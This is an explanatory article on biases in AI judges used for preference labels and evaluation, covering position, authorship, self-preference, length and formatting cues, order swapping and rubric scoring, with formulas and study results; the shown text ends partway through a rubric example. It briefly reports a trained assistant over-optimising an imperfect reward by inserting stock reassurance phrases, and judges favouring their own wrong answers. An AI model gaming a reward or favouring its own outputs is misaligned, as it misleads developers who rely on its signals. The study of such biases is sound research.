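# Debiasing techniques for AI feedback and how much bias they remove

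## How AI feedback is produced and how bias in it is measured

AI feedback consists of judgments by a language model, called the judge, that developers use to rank answers or to train a model. The judge either grades single answers or chooses between two. Developers adopted AI feedback mainly because human labels are slow and expensive to collect. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) estimates that labels from a language model cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

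A judge also responds to things other than the quality of an answer. It may favour an answer that is longer, has bullet points, comes first or carries a well-known author's name. A surface feature of an answer or its presentation is a cue if it can sway the judge while the substance stays the same. Debiasing techniques are meant to reduce the influence of cues. Assessing how well they work requires knowing where in the process the judgments arise and what should count as bias.

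### From a prompt to a verdict

The judge receives a prompt, two answers to it and instructions. The answers may come from one model or two. The judge then picks answer A, answer B or, if the instructions allow it, a tie. To compare models, analysts count each model's wins over many prompts and turn the counts into a ranking. When the verdicts are used for training, each becomes a preference label, a record that one answer beat the other, and a model learns from many thousands of these labels.

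*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), an early and influential paper from the AI company Anthropic, aimed to train a harmless assistant without any human labels of harm. The assistant wrote two answers to each of 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful output. A separate language model, the judge, then read the conversation, the two answers as options (A) and (B), and one principle for choosing between them, drawn at random from a list of 16. One principle asked for the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers scaled the probabilities that the judge assigned to (A) and (B) to sum to one and used the result as a soft label, which worked much better than a plain 0 or 1. When the judge reasoned step by step first, its probabilities were so extreme that the researchers clamped them to between 40 and 60 percent. They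 mixed these labels with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. With too much training, the assistant began to put stock phrases of reassurance into most of its answers to hostile prompts, an early example of a model optimising too hard against an imperfect reward.

Lee and colleagues, at Google, asked whether AI labels could replace human ones altogether. Their judge, PaLM 2 Large, read a description of the task, sometimes a few worked examples, and the two candidates; they compared the probabilities of its answering "1" or "2", averaging over both orders of the candidates. Human raters preferred the summaries of the resulting model to those of its starting point, a model fine-tuned only on example summaries, 71% of the time. With human labels the figure was 73%, and the difference was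 not statistically significant. They also tried a shortcut without a reward model, in which the judge rates each answer from 1 to 10 during training. The score is the average of the ten grades, each weighted by the probability that the judge gives it:

$$s(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x)$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the answer. The researchers then rescaled it to run from −1 to 1.

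A reward model has to turn choices between pairs into one number per answer. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer $R$ to a prompt $Q$ a score $r$, and makes the probability of a win depend only on the difference between two scores:

$$P(R_1 \succ R_2 \mid Q)=\sigma\big(r(Q,R_1)-r(Q,R_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels. A leaderboard can use the same formula with one strength per model instead of one score per answer. Fitting it is then a logistic regression on wins and losses.

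The formula also shows how a judge's bias passes to the models trained on its labels. Suppose a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The scores that best fit its labels differ by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, so the reward model adds that much for length alone, and a model trained on those rewards can raise its score on every prompt by writing more. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the general point that AI feedback replaces the human probability of preferring an answer with the judge's, and that bias in the judge's probability can distort the training objective.

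Current pipelines often omit the reward model. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes how developers trained a family of Japanese and English models. For each prompt, they sampled four answers and had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, grade them for helpfulness from 1 to 10. The best answer became the "chosen" one and the worst the "rejected" one, provided that the best scored above 6 and beat the worst by at least 2 points. With a smaller set that the same judge graded for safety, this gave 154,561 pairs for the smaller of two models. The developers trained on these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the likelihood of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one while keeping the model close to its starting point. They then evaluated the finished models partly with another AI judge, GPT-5.4.

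Some preference pairs, however, are made without a judge. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) reports that a language model judged only half of the pairs in the DPO data of Olmo 3, an open model family. Each of the other pairs combines an answer from a large model, labelled as chosen, with one from a much smaller model. Tülu 3, an earlier open model, used a single judge, GPT-4o, to rate answers from a pool of 22 models. Judges can also be used later, during reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a setup in which programs check mathematics, code and whether answers follow precise instructions, while a judge, Qwen3 32B, scores general chat answers between 0 and 1. About a fifth of the prompts for the reasoning version of the model were chat prompts.

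### Where a correction can act

A correction can enter this process at four points.

1. On the input, before judging. The operator can strip the formatting, hide the author's name or show the answers in both orders.
2. On the judge's instructions. The prompt can tell the judge to ignore a cue, list separate criteria or supply a trusted answer for comparison.
3. On the scores, afterwards. Analysts can adjust the judge's probabilities, estimate the effect of a cue and subtract it, or throw out suspect pairs.
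4. On the judge's training. Developers can retrain the judge on examples in which the cue marks the worse answer.

Retraining requires access to the judge's weights, so people who rent a proprietary model can use only the other three options. The developers of LLM-jp-4 used two of them. They instructed the judge in its prompt not to penalise differences in reasoning length, and after scoring they discarded every pair in which one final answer had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. The filter limits the length difference within a pair, but it doesn't correct a judge that picks the longer answer within that limit. It also has no obvious counterpart when the judge's score is used directly as the reward, as in Olmo 3's chat training, because there is no finished set of pairs to filter.

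### When a preference is a bias

To isolate a cue, researchers build cue-perturbed pairs, which are two versions of one answer that differ in the cue and as little as possible in anything else. Other differences are hard to avoid. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite an answer to add a cue such as jargon or a list. Since any rewriting may leave other traces, they had the model rewrite the result again without the cue, and compared the two rewrites. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) asked a model to expand 50 short answers without adding content, but 16 of the results were shorter than the originals, so he had to score each verdict by actual length. In his formatting pairs, the version in markdown (headers, bullets, bold type) at first always came first, so a preference for the first answer would have looked like a preference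 for markdown. He added copies with the order reversed to separate the two.

Even when the pairs are clean, a judge that prefers the formatted version may not be biased, because formatting can help the reader. A numbered list, for example, can make a procedure easier to follow. Soumik and one volunteer read 30 of the formatting pairs and chose the markdown version 57% of the time, while the five judges chose it between 53% and 97% of the time on the same pairs. He concludes that four of the five judges are biased. The gap for the most extreme judge is too large to be explained by the small sample, but the human figure is uncertain, because the two readers chose markdown 63% and 50% of the time and agreed on barely more than half the pairs. The preference also varied by subject, with Gemini 2.5 Pro favouring markdown in every mathematics pair but only slightly in creative writing. Soumik allows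 that judges may prefer markdown on technical questions because it makes the answers easier to read.

A correction can thus aim either for indifference, where the judge picks each version half the time (or calls a tie), or for the rate at which people prefer each version. Bharadwaj and colleagues use the human rate, taking the majority of three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per cue. The choice of target affects which preferences count as bias. Reward models in their study strongly favoured structured answers, but so did people, and disagreement with the human majority was lowest on this cue, at about 15%. Judges favoured flattering answers in some 75 to 85% of pairs, while people did so in about 50%.

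A judge should surely be indifferent to the order of the answers and the name of the author, because neither is part of the answer. For length and formatting, the human rate is a better standard, at least when the product is meant for human readers. But people have weaknesses too, and a judge that matched them exactly would copy those. For example, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier findings that agreement with the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of which answer a human rater will choose.

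### The measures

The most direct measure is the bias score. Over $N$ pairs of equal substance, let $n_{\text{cue}}$ be the number in which the judge picks the version with the cue and $n_{\text{plain}}$ the number in which it picks the other:

$$b=\frac{n_{\text{cue}}-n_{\text{plain}}}{N}$$

The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no net preference. Soumik tested his judges between April and June 2025 and found scores for markdown from 0.10 (GPT-4o) to 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Some papers report only the share of pairs in which the cue wins, which Bharadwaj and colleagues call the skew rate $s$. Without ties, the score is $b=2s-1$.

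A skew equal to the human one can still hide disagreement about individual pairs. If people and a judge each pick the formatted version 60% of the time but independently of one another, they will differ on 48% of the pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore add a miscalibration rate, the share of pairs on which the judge departs from the human majority:

$$\text{Miscal}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lvert m_i-h_i\rvert$$

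Here $m_i$ is 1 if the judge prefers the version with the cue and 0 otherwise, and $h_i$ is defined the same way for the human majority. The average across the five cues (length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness) was 39.4%.

Order has a measure of its own. Order consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge names the same answer as the winner after the two change places:

$$C=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb 1\big[v(A_i,B_i)=v(B_i,A_i)\big]$$

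where $v$ denotes the winning answer, whichever place it stands in, and $\mathbb 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 if it does not. A judge can have no net position bias and still score badly here. Imagine 100 pairs in which it picks the first place in both orders 15 times and the second place in both orders 15 times: the two tendencies cancel, yet 30 verdicts depend on the order alone. Something like this seems to happen in practice. On identical answers none of Soumik's judges had a position bias above 0.04. But when he ran ordinary pairs in both orders and recorded a tie wherever the verdicts clashed, GPT-4o's share of ties rose from 4% to 21%.

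A judge that calls everything a tie has a bias score of zero but is useless, so judges also need a test of resolution, which is the ability to tell apart answers that really differ in quality. The strictest such test uses pairs in which the cue favours the wrong answer, and reports the share that the judge gets right. LLMBar, a public benchmark, contains 419 pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially attractive. On 200 of these pairs, Soumik's uncorrected judges scored between 66.5% (Llama 3.3 70B) and 83.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro).

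The commonest measure of all is agreement with human labels. For $D$ pairs with human choices $h_i$ it is

$$\text{Agreement}=\frac1D\sum_{i=1}^{D}\mathbb 1\Big[\arg\max_j P_{ij}=h_i\Big]$$

with $P_{ij}$ the judge's probability for answer $j$ in pair $i$. The figure depends on which pairs go in: Lee and colleagues, for their summaries, kept only pairs on which the human raters had been confident. It also includes lucky hits, which Cohen's kappa removes by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that chance would produce: $\kappa=(p_o-p_e)/(1-p_e)$. Soumik's best configuration agreed with people on 71.0% of pairs. Chance alone would have given about 36%, and kappa comes to 0.549.

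### Why agreement can rise while bias stays

Soumik's data show that higher agreement does not necessarily mean less bias. His strongest correction combined a list of criteria with step-by-step reasoning and ran each pair in both orders. The table shows its effects on agreement and on the bias score for length.

| Judge | Agreement before | Agreement after | Length bias before | Length bias after |
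|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | −0.12 | +0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | +0.24 | +0.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | +0.44 | +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | −0.04 | +0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | +0.40 | +0.32 |

Agreement rose for four judges, and all four shifted towards the longer answer. The one judge whose length bias fell lost a little agreement. Claude Sonnet 4 gained the most agreement, but its bias towards markdown also rose from 0.68 to 0.73. There were only 50 length pairs, so some of these shifts amount to a handful of verdicts, and any single row is weak evidence. Still, the gain in agreement did not come from a general fall in bias.

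The human labels are part of the explanation. People also favour longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment in which a language model told only to prefer length reproduced about 57% of the human choices in two large collections. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one of two answers in a widely used training set had a list or similar structure, the human label went to that answer 65.5% of the time. A judge that relies more on length and structure can therefore agree more often with the human labels. Ties may also contribute. People called 24% of Soumik's pairs a tie, while Gemini 2.5 Flash called only 4% a tie before the correction and 16% after it. That increase can bring it closer to the human labels regardless of any change in its preference for length.

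According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, two methods weakened the link between length and reward, but they also lowered accuracy on human preferences and more than doubled failures on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

### The share of the bias removed

To compare corrections across studies one needs a common scale. The share removed relates the change to the distance that the judge had to travel:

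$$\text{share removed}=\frac{\text{before}-\text{after}}{\text{before}-\text{target}}$$

Suppose a judge picks the formatted version of an answer 80% of the time before a correction and 65% after it. If the target is indifference (50%), the correction has removed 15 of 30 points, or half the bias, and the residual bias is 15 points. If the target is a human rate of 57%, the correction has removed 15 of 23 points, or about 65% of the bias, and the residual bias is 8 points. A correction that brought the judge down to 50% would remove 100% of the bias relative to indifference and 130% relative to the human rate. Any share above 100% is overcorrection, meaning the judge now penalises the cue relative to the target.

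The share of bias removed is only as accurate as the estimate of the target. Soumik gives his 57% human rate a margin of error of about 13 points either way. If the true human rate were 44%, the correction from 80% to 65% would have removed 42% of the bias. If it were 70%, the same correction would have a share of 150%, which is an overcorrection. The formula also gives misleading results when a judge starts close to its target. GPT-4o chose markdown 53% of the time, 4 points below the human average, so a correction that lowered its rate to 49% would have a share of −100%. For judges like this, the distance from the target in percentage points, before and after correction, is more useful.

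## Swapping the order of the answers and the name of their author

Whoever runs an LLM judge chooses the order of the answers in the prompt and the author name shown above each one, and can change either without editing the answers. Length and formatting are harder to deal with because they are part of the answer itself. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) explains that position is a feature of the query rather than the item being judged, so collecting verdicts in both orders makes it possible to separate the effect of position from quality.

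To correct for the bias, the operator has the judge compare the same two answers twice, once under each value of the irrelevant feature, such as the answers' order or their author's name, and then combines the verdicts so that the feature's effect cancels. This doesn't require retraining the judge or knowing the direction of its bias in advance, but every comparison takes two calls instead of one.

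### How the effect of order cancels

Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability that answer A wins divided by the probability that answer B wins, so zero means an even chance. Suppose that the judge's log-odds have two parts: $d$, the difference in quality as the judge sees it, and $p$, a bonus for whichever answer stands first. With A first the log-odds are $d+p$, and with A second they are $d-p$. For $d=0.5$ and $p=0.8$,

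$$P(\text{A wins}\mid\text{A first})=\sigma(1.3)=0.79,\qquad P(\text{A wins}\mid\text{A second})=\sigma(-0.3)=0.43$$

A is the clear favourite in one order and a slight underdog in the other. If the operator averages the log-odds, the bonus drops out:

$$\tfrac12\big[(d+p)+(d-p)\big]=d=0.5,\qquad \sigma(0.5)=0.62$$

A judge with the same view of quality but no position effect would also give A a 62% chance. Averaging the two probabilities instead gives nearly the same result, 61%. But many operators look only at the verdicts and record a tie if the two disagree. In the example, the more probable verdict is whichever answer comes first, so the result is a tie and the judge's mild preference for A is lost.

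*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that averaging probabilities always picks the same winner as averaging log-odds, but understates the margin whenever the judge has both a position effect and a preference. The understatement is trivial in the example because $p$ is small. With $p=3$, the two probabilities are 0.97 and 0.08, and their average is 0.52, whereas averaging log-odds gives 0.62. A reward model trained on such averages would underestimate how strongly the judge prefers one answer to another.

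The same shrinkage can make a judge look less discerning than it is. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that estimate each judge's sensitivity to quality, then weight or drop judges accordingly. Let $D$ be the share of picks that go to the answer shown first minus the share that go to the answer shown second, when the two are equally good. For pairs of similar quality, an analyst who averages over both orders and ignores position recovers only about $1-D^2$ of the judge's true sensitivity. A judge that picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time has $D=0.8$, so it appears to have only 36% of its true sensitivity. The team checked the formula on 15 judges, estimating position effects on one set of prompts and sensitivity on another. The logarithms of predicted and observed shrinkage correlated at 0.99. For Llama 4 Scout, swapping and averaging recovered only 54%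 of its sensitivity.

Averaging needs the judge's probabilities, and Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, note that most of the providers in their study do not expose them. This helps explain why the tie rule is so common. Its behaviour depends on how the judge produces a verdict. If the judge always gives the more probable one, the rule keeps a verdict only when the quality difference outweighs the position effect, that is, when $|d|>|p|$. If verdicts are random draws from the judge's probabilities, the example ends in a tie 54% of the time, and A wins 73% of the remaining cases. The odds among those remaining cases are

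$$\frac{\sigma(d+p)\,\sigma(d-p)}{\sigma(-d-p)\,\sigma(-d+p)}=e^{2d}$$

which does not contain $p$. Under this model the position effect can't tilt the verdicts that survive, but it does reduce their number.

Graded verdicts recover some of the information that the tie rule discards. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) converts five verdicts, from "A much better" to "B much better", into margins from +2 to −2 for the answer in slot A. Swapping the answers reverses the sign of the judge's preference for an answer but not of its preference for a slot. Suppose the judge rates slot A much better in one order (+2) and slightly better in the other (+1). Half the sum of the margins, 1.5, is the slot bias, and half their difference, 0.5, is the preference for the answer that was in slot A first, which the tie rule would have discarded. The split is less reliable near the ends of the scale, because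 a verdict that is already "much better" cannot go higher to reflect slot bias.

Analysts can also estimate $p$ from a whole collection of comparisons and subtract it, so not every pair has to be judged in both orders. Cai and colleagues add one order term per judge to the Bradley–Terry model. In one test, on five order-sensitive judges, only 5% of the comparisons appeared in the swapped order. Model rankings from a fit that ignored order became much worse at predicting human choices, while the fit with an order term stayed stable. But the order must vary across comparisons. If a new model always appears first and the baseline always second, no amount of data can distinguish a bonus for first place from better answers by the new model.

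### When the position effect depends on the answers

The cancellation requires $p$ to be the same in both orders of a pair, which it may not be. Suppose being placed first adds 0.8 to the log-odds of a long answer but only 0.2 to those of a short one, and that A is long and B short. With A first, the log-odds for A are $0.5+0.8=1.3$, and with B first they are $0.5-0.2=0.3$. The average is 0.8 rather than 0.5, so A's probability is 0.69 instead of 0.62. Half the difference between the two bonuses remains in the result and looks like a difference in quality.

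Once an operator combines the results from both orders, the combined result is the same whichever order came first, so order consistency is 100% by construction. Repeating the swap therefore cannot reveal the error, and a perfect consistency score is not evidence that order has stopped affecting the judgments.

The assumption that position adds a fixed bonus to an option's score can be tested better with more than two options. *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) describes a method that shifts a list of $K$ options one place at a time until every option has been in every position, then averages the logarithms of the probabilities. If each option's score is its merit plus a bonus for its position, this removes position effects exactly. Yet reversing the list still changed the answer on 13.8% of the items in one text-classification set and 18.3% in another. According to the report, the shifts do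 not control for which options are next to each other, and how a language model processes each option depends on the others in the prompt. The same check is impossible with two answers, which have only two orders, but the result makes a purely additive position effect doubtful.

A bonus that differs from one pair to the next is less of a problem. If it is the same in both orders of a given pair, averaging log-odds still removes it, because the correction is calculated separately for each pair. Methods that fit a single $p$ per judge can't correct for this variation. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six small judges compare 200 school texts for readability and 200 student essays for quality, always in both orders. When GPT-5.4-mini's verdict changed with the order, it had favoured the first text in 97% of cases for the school texts and in 3% for the essays. Two of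 the other judges showed almost as large a reversal. Subtracting a coefficient estimated on the school texts from the verdicts on the essays would have made the bias worse.

### How much order still matters

As soon as researchers began to use language models as judges, they noticed that the order of the answers affected the verdicts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) measured how often a verdict stayed the same when the answers were swapped, and found that most judges favoured the first answer. But *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) cites experiments in which GPT-4 tended to pick the first answer and ChatGPT the second. Norman and colleagues report that 25% to 50% of verdicts in earlier work changed with the order, citing *Large Language Models Are Not Fair Evaluators* among others. They also quote *Split and Merge*, where consistency rose from about 60% to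 85% after debiasing. Lee and colleagues were also early to use swapping in training, where they averaged the labels from both orders.

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 differ on how much the problem has shrunk. Norman and colleagues tested 16 judges on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with human preferences, and on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, used 500 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares chatbots. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) covers three smaller judges and 1,120 pairs. *LLMAdBench* (2026) covers eight judges of answers that contain advertising, and *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) covers judges of long texts.

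| Source | Material | Verdicts that changed with the order |
|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | MT-Bench | 9% (median of 16 judges) |
| Norman and colleagues | JudgeBench | 17% (median of 16 judges) |
| Yin and colleagues | Chatbot Arena | 13% (Claude Opus 4.6), 16% (Gemma 4 26B), 20% (gpt-oss-120b) |
| Brocai and Becker | School texts | 16% to 24% (five judges), 78% (Gemma 3 4B) |
| *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* | Mixed answer pairs | 25% (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite), 44% (Qwen3 4B), 76% (Llama 3 8B) |
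| *LLMAdBench* | Answers with advertising | 31% (mean of eight judges), 24% (best judge) |
| *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* | Long texts (WP-Bench) | 79% (GPT-4o-mini) |

The counts are not strictly comparable. The study of long texts, for instance, counts only pairs in which the judge chose the answer in the same position both times, whereas *LLMAdBench* also counts pairs in which a tie did not remain a tie. But the differences between materials are too large for definitions alone to explain. GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 13% of pairs in MT-Bench, 38% in JudgeBench and 79% in the long texts.

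A judge's low position bias on one benchmark is a poor guide to its bias on another. Norman and colleagues measured position bias on MT-Bench as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts favouring the answer shown first. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 4 points. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports on the same model's verdicts on SummEval, a collection of rated news summaries. On 908 pairs where swapping the order led to conflicting verdicts, the model chose whichever summary came second both times in 794 cases and whichever came first both times in one. Its fitted position coefficient was −2.35. If this enters the log-odds as $p$ does above, the second of two equally good summaries would win 91% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a coefficient of −0.11 on the same material, which is close to neutral.

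Soumik's scores of at most 0.04 came from pairs of identical answers, on which the judges could declare a tie. A tie is the obvious verdict on identical answers, so this test may miss a bias that appears only when a judge compares two different texts. Norman and colleagues tested one of Soumik's judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on real answers from MT-Bench and found that its verdicts were 12.5 percentage points from an even split, which would be 0.25 on Soumik's scale if there were no ties. Gemini 2.5 Pro was only 0.2 points from an even split.

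Larger and newer models have less position bias on average, but not reliably. Of the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues audited for bias, Qwen3 8B had the strongest position bias, at 19 points, and GPT-5.4 still had 8. Judges generally changed more verdicts on the harder benchmark than on the easier one, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed fewer. All these results come from judges with any built-in reasoning switched off, so they may not hold when the same models run normally.

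Asking the judge again in the same order does not reveal position bias. Qwen3 8B gave almost exactly the same verdicts on repeated runs, with a reliability of 0.992, because it favoured the same position each time. Random variation can also reverse a verdict when the order is swapped. If a judge has no position bias and independently picks answer A with probability 0.62 on each run, its verdicts in the two orders will differ 47% of the time. This variation is much smaller at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output nearly deterministic.

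### What the tie rule costs

Reversals would do little harm to a ranking if they occurred mainly on pairs of nearly equal quality. The additive model predicts that they do, because a modest bonus can overturn only a small difference in quality. Brocai and Becker found this pattern. GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders 66% of the time on the quarter of school-text pairs that teachers had rated most alike, and 96% of the time on the quarter they had rated furthest apart.

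Swapping helped even their weakest judge produce a usable ranking. Gemma 3 4B kept its verdict on only 22% of the school-text pairs when the order was swapped, and favoured the first text in almost every other case. Yet the ranking from its verdicts in both orders correlated at 0.68 with the teachers' ranking, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5.4-nano, which kept 78% of its verdicts. The few pairs on which Gemma 3 4B gave the same verdict in both orders were evidently enough to put the texts in roughly the right order. A leaderboard of closely matched models offers fewer such pairs, and a judge like this would leave most comparisons undecided. No rule for combining verdicts can help if they contain no information about quality. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, one of the judges that Liu and colleagues examined, picked the first answer in more than 99% of swapped comparisons, and its estimated sensitivity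 to quality was zero even with a position term.

The gain is modest for single verdicts. When Soumik applied the swap and the tie rule alone, agreement with human labels on MT-Bench rose for all five judges, by 0.7 to 4.7 points. Only the largest gain, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, was statistically significant, and it did not survive a correction for multiple comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement rose by 0.8 points, but 32.8% of pairs ended in ties. Prompting it to reason and score separate criteria cut this to 12.5% under the same rule, because its two verdicts then differed less often. The rule also discards correct verdicts on pairs with one clearly better answer, so it makes most sense where a tie is a legitimate outcome or where an analyst will add up many comparisons.

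Developers of training data can drop the pairs whose verdict changes when the answers are swapped, which leaves a smaller set of mostly easy comparisons, or keep them with a soft label near one half. If the judge's probabilities are available, developers can avoid this choice by averaging the log-odds across the two orders, provided that the position effect is roughly the same in both.

### Hiding or exchanging the author's name

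The same algebra applies to an author's name. Let $n$ be the bonus a judge gives an answer for carrying the more prestigious of two names. The log-odds are $d+n$ with that name on answer A and $d-n$ with the names exchanged, so the average is again $d$. It is usually simpler to leave the names out and label the answers A and B, which requires no extra call. Exchanging the names is mainly useful for measuring how much they matter, or when the operator cannot remove them.

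An operator can swap the order and the names in the same two calls, showing A first under one name and then second under the other. The log-odds are then $d+p+n$ and $d-p-n$, so averaging them cancels both the order effect $p$ and the name effect $n$. Two calls are not enough to separate the effects; estimating each one takes further calls in which only the order or only the names change. As with order swapping alone, an effect cancels fully only if it is the same size in both calls. A judge might believe a false name when it suits the text and discount it when it doesn't, in which case $n would differ between the calls and part of it would remain in the average.

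Yin and colleagues ran a small experiment of this type, but their label said who had made a verdict, not who had written an answer. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to check an earlier judgment for bias and then decide again. One version of the prompt described the judgment as the model's own, and an otherwise identical version attributed it to a different model. Across seven types of bias, with 500 samples each, accuracy differed by at most 0.8 points. The attribution therefore had almost no effect, at least for this judge and this task.

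### When the text gives the author away

An answer keeps its author's style after the name is removed. A language model may favour its own answers, a tendency called self-preference, even when the prompt doesn't name their author. This tendency is hard to measure because the model's own answers may be better. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* could not determine whether its judges had this bias, because it is difficult to rephrase an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, a problem that later researchers have also faced.

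Statistical adjustment has a similar problem. Liu and colleagues include a term in their model for answers from the judge's own model family. They show that with two families, a change in estimated answer quality can exactly offset a change in estimated favouritism, so the data fit both explanations equally well. Soumik's original test had a more basic limitation. It compared only answers from Gemini and Claude, so it could not show whether GPT-4o or Llama prefers its own work. He later added pairs that covered all the judges' families.

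Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, avoided part of the problem by using questions with known answers. Five open models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their choices. The same models then judged these answers in pairs. Mahbub and Feng presented each pair in both orders, discarded verdicts that changed with the order, and kept only pairs with exactly one correct answer. They call self-preference harmful when a judge prefers its own wrong answer to another model's correct one. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own answer in 73% of its comparisons with other models, but its answer was the correct one in only 66%. Weaker models preferred their own answers less often than those answers were correct.

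Mahbub and Feng base their correction on a hypothesis from a 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng that judges favour their own answers partly because they recognise them. In a separate prompt, they asked each judge which of the two answers it had written. In the harmful cases, recognising an answer correlated with preferring it at 0.63. They then had another model replace two words in the judge's own explanation with synonyms. The table gives the effect on four further judges in cases where the judge's own answer was wrong. An accuracy of 27% means the judge chose the correct rival answer in 27% of these cases.

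| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong choices removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 9% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.3% | 31.4% | 4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 9% |

The improvement is consistent but small, and the last column does not measure the share of bias removed. A judge that has misread a passage will often choose its own wrong answer because the answer fits that misreading, and it would make the same choice if the answer had a different author. Nobody knows how many wrong answers an impartial judge with the same misreadings would choose, so there is no clear baseline for calculating the remaining bias.

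Replacing words could also have made the judge's answer worse, which would lower its win rate without any change in favouritism. Two checks suggest this is not the main explanation. The same replacements affected a judge's preferences much less when it compared answers by two other models than when one of the answers was its own. Human annotators, five for each of 500 examples, also saw no difference in quality between the original and altered versions. The role of recognition is less certain. Mistral Small had the largest gain in the table, but it identified its own answers only 8% of the time before the change and 7% after, so lost recognition can hardly explain its improvement.

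Mahbub and Feng had the judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. The judges then recognised their own answers more often, and harmful self-preference rose, which is the opposite of what would be expected if familiar wording drives self-preference. With style held equal, the answers differed only in what they claimed, and the judge chose the claim it agreed with. The paraphrases might also have weakened the rival's arguments, and the human check covered only the synonyms, but this would not obviously explain why recognition improved as well.

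A further experiment separated style from belief. Mahbub and Feng paired the judge's chosen option with an explanation written by the rival, and the rival's option with an explanation written by the judge. The three stronger models became more likely to pick the rival's correct option when it came with their own explanation, so wording does matter to them, even when it supports an option they didn't originally choose. The weaker models became less accurate, as if the rival's explanation had strengthened their belief in their own wrong option.

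The synonym method does some harm when the judge's own answer is correct. Across all pairs with one correct answer, including those the judge had answered correctly, accuracy rose for six of nine models but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3 and by 1.1 for Llama 4 Maverick, two of the strongest judges in the original group. The method weakens justified confidence as well as favouritism, and for these two judges the loss was greater than the gain.

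Mahbub and Feng recommend that a model not judge contests it takes part in. This removes self-recognition more thoroughly than any rewriting could, and it requires no change to the answers. But a judge from another model family can still share the author's mistaken belief, and will then prefer the wrong answer because of its content.

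## Scoring against a rubric of separate criteria

A rubric changes the judge's instructions to address the effects of length and formatting, which swapping the answers can't cancel. The operator lists the qualities that matter, the judge scores each one, and the scores are combined into a verdict. A neat layout should have less influence on a narrow question, such as whether the facts are right, than on the broad question of which answer is better.

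### Three forms of rubric

Rubrics differ in how many calls they take and in whether the judge or the operator combines the scores.

- **All criteria in one call.** The judge scores each criterion in turn and usually adds an overall verdict in the same reply. This takes no more calls than a plain comparison, but the judge sees its earlier scores as it writes the later ones, and it can weigh them as it likes in the verdict.
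- **One call per criterion.** The judge considers a single criterion at a time and the operator combines the results. With $K$ criteria and both answer orders, one comparison takes $2K$ calls.
- **A yes/no checklist.** The judge answers specific questions, such as whether a reply states the dose, and the total of the yeses fixes the verdict.

Whenever the operator does the combining, the usual formula is a weighted sum:

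$$S=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k s_k,\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k=1$$

where $s_k$ is the score on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ its weight. On a checklist, $s_k$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Short checklists cost resolution, because five equally weighted questions allow only six totals. If two answers each satisfy every item with probability 0.8, independently, they will tie 32% of the time.

Suppose a rubric gives correctness a weight of 0.6, completeness 0.3 and style 0.1, with each scored from 1 to 5. One answer is plain and correct, and the other is well formatted but contains a factual error.

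| Answer | Correctness | Completeness | Style | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, correct | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.8 |
| Formatted, with an error | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Formatted, with an error, if the formatting also adds a point to correctness and completeness | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.4 |

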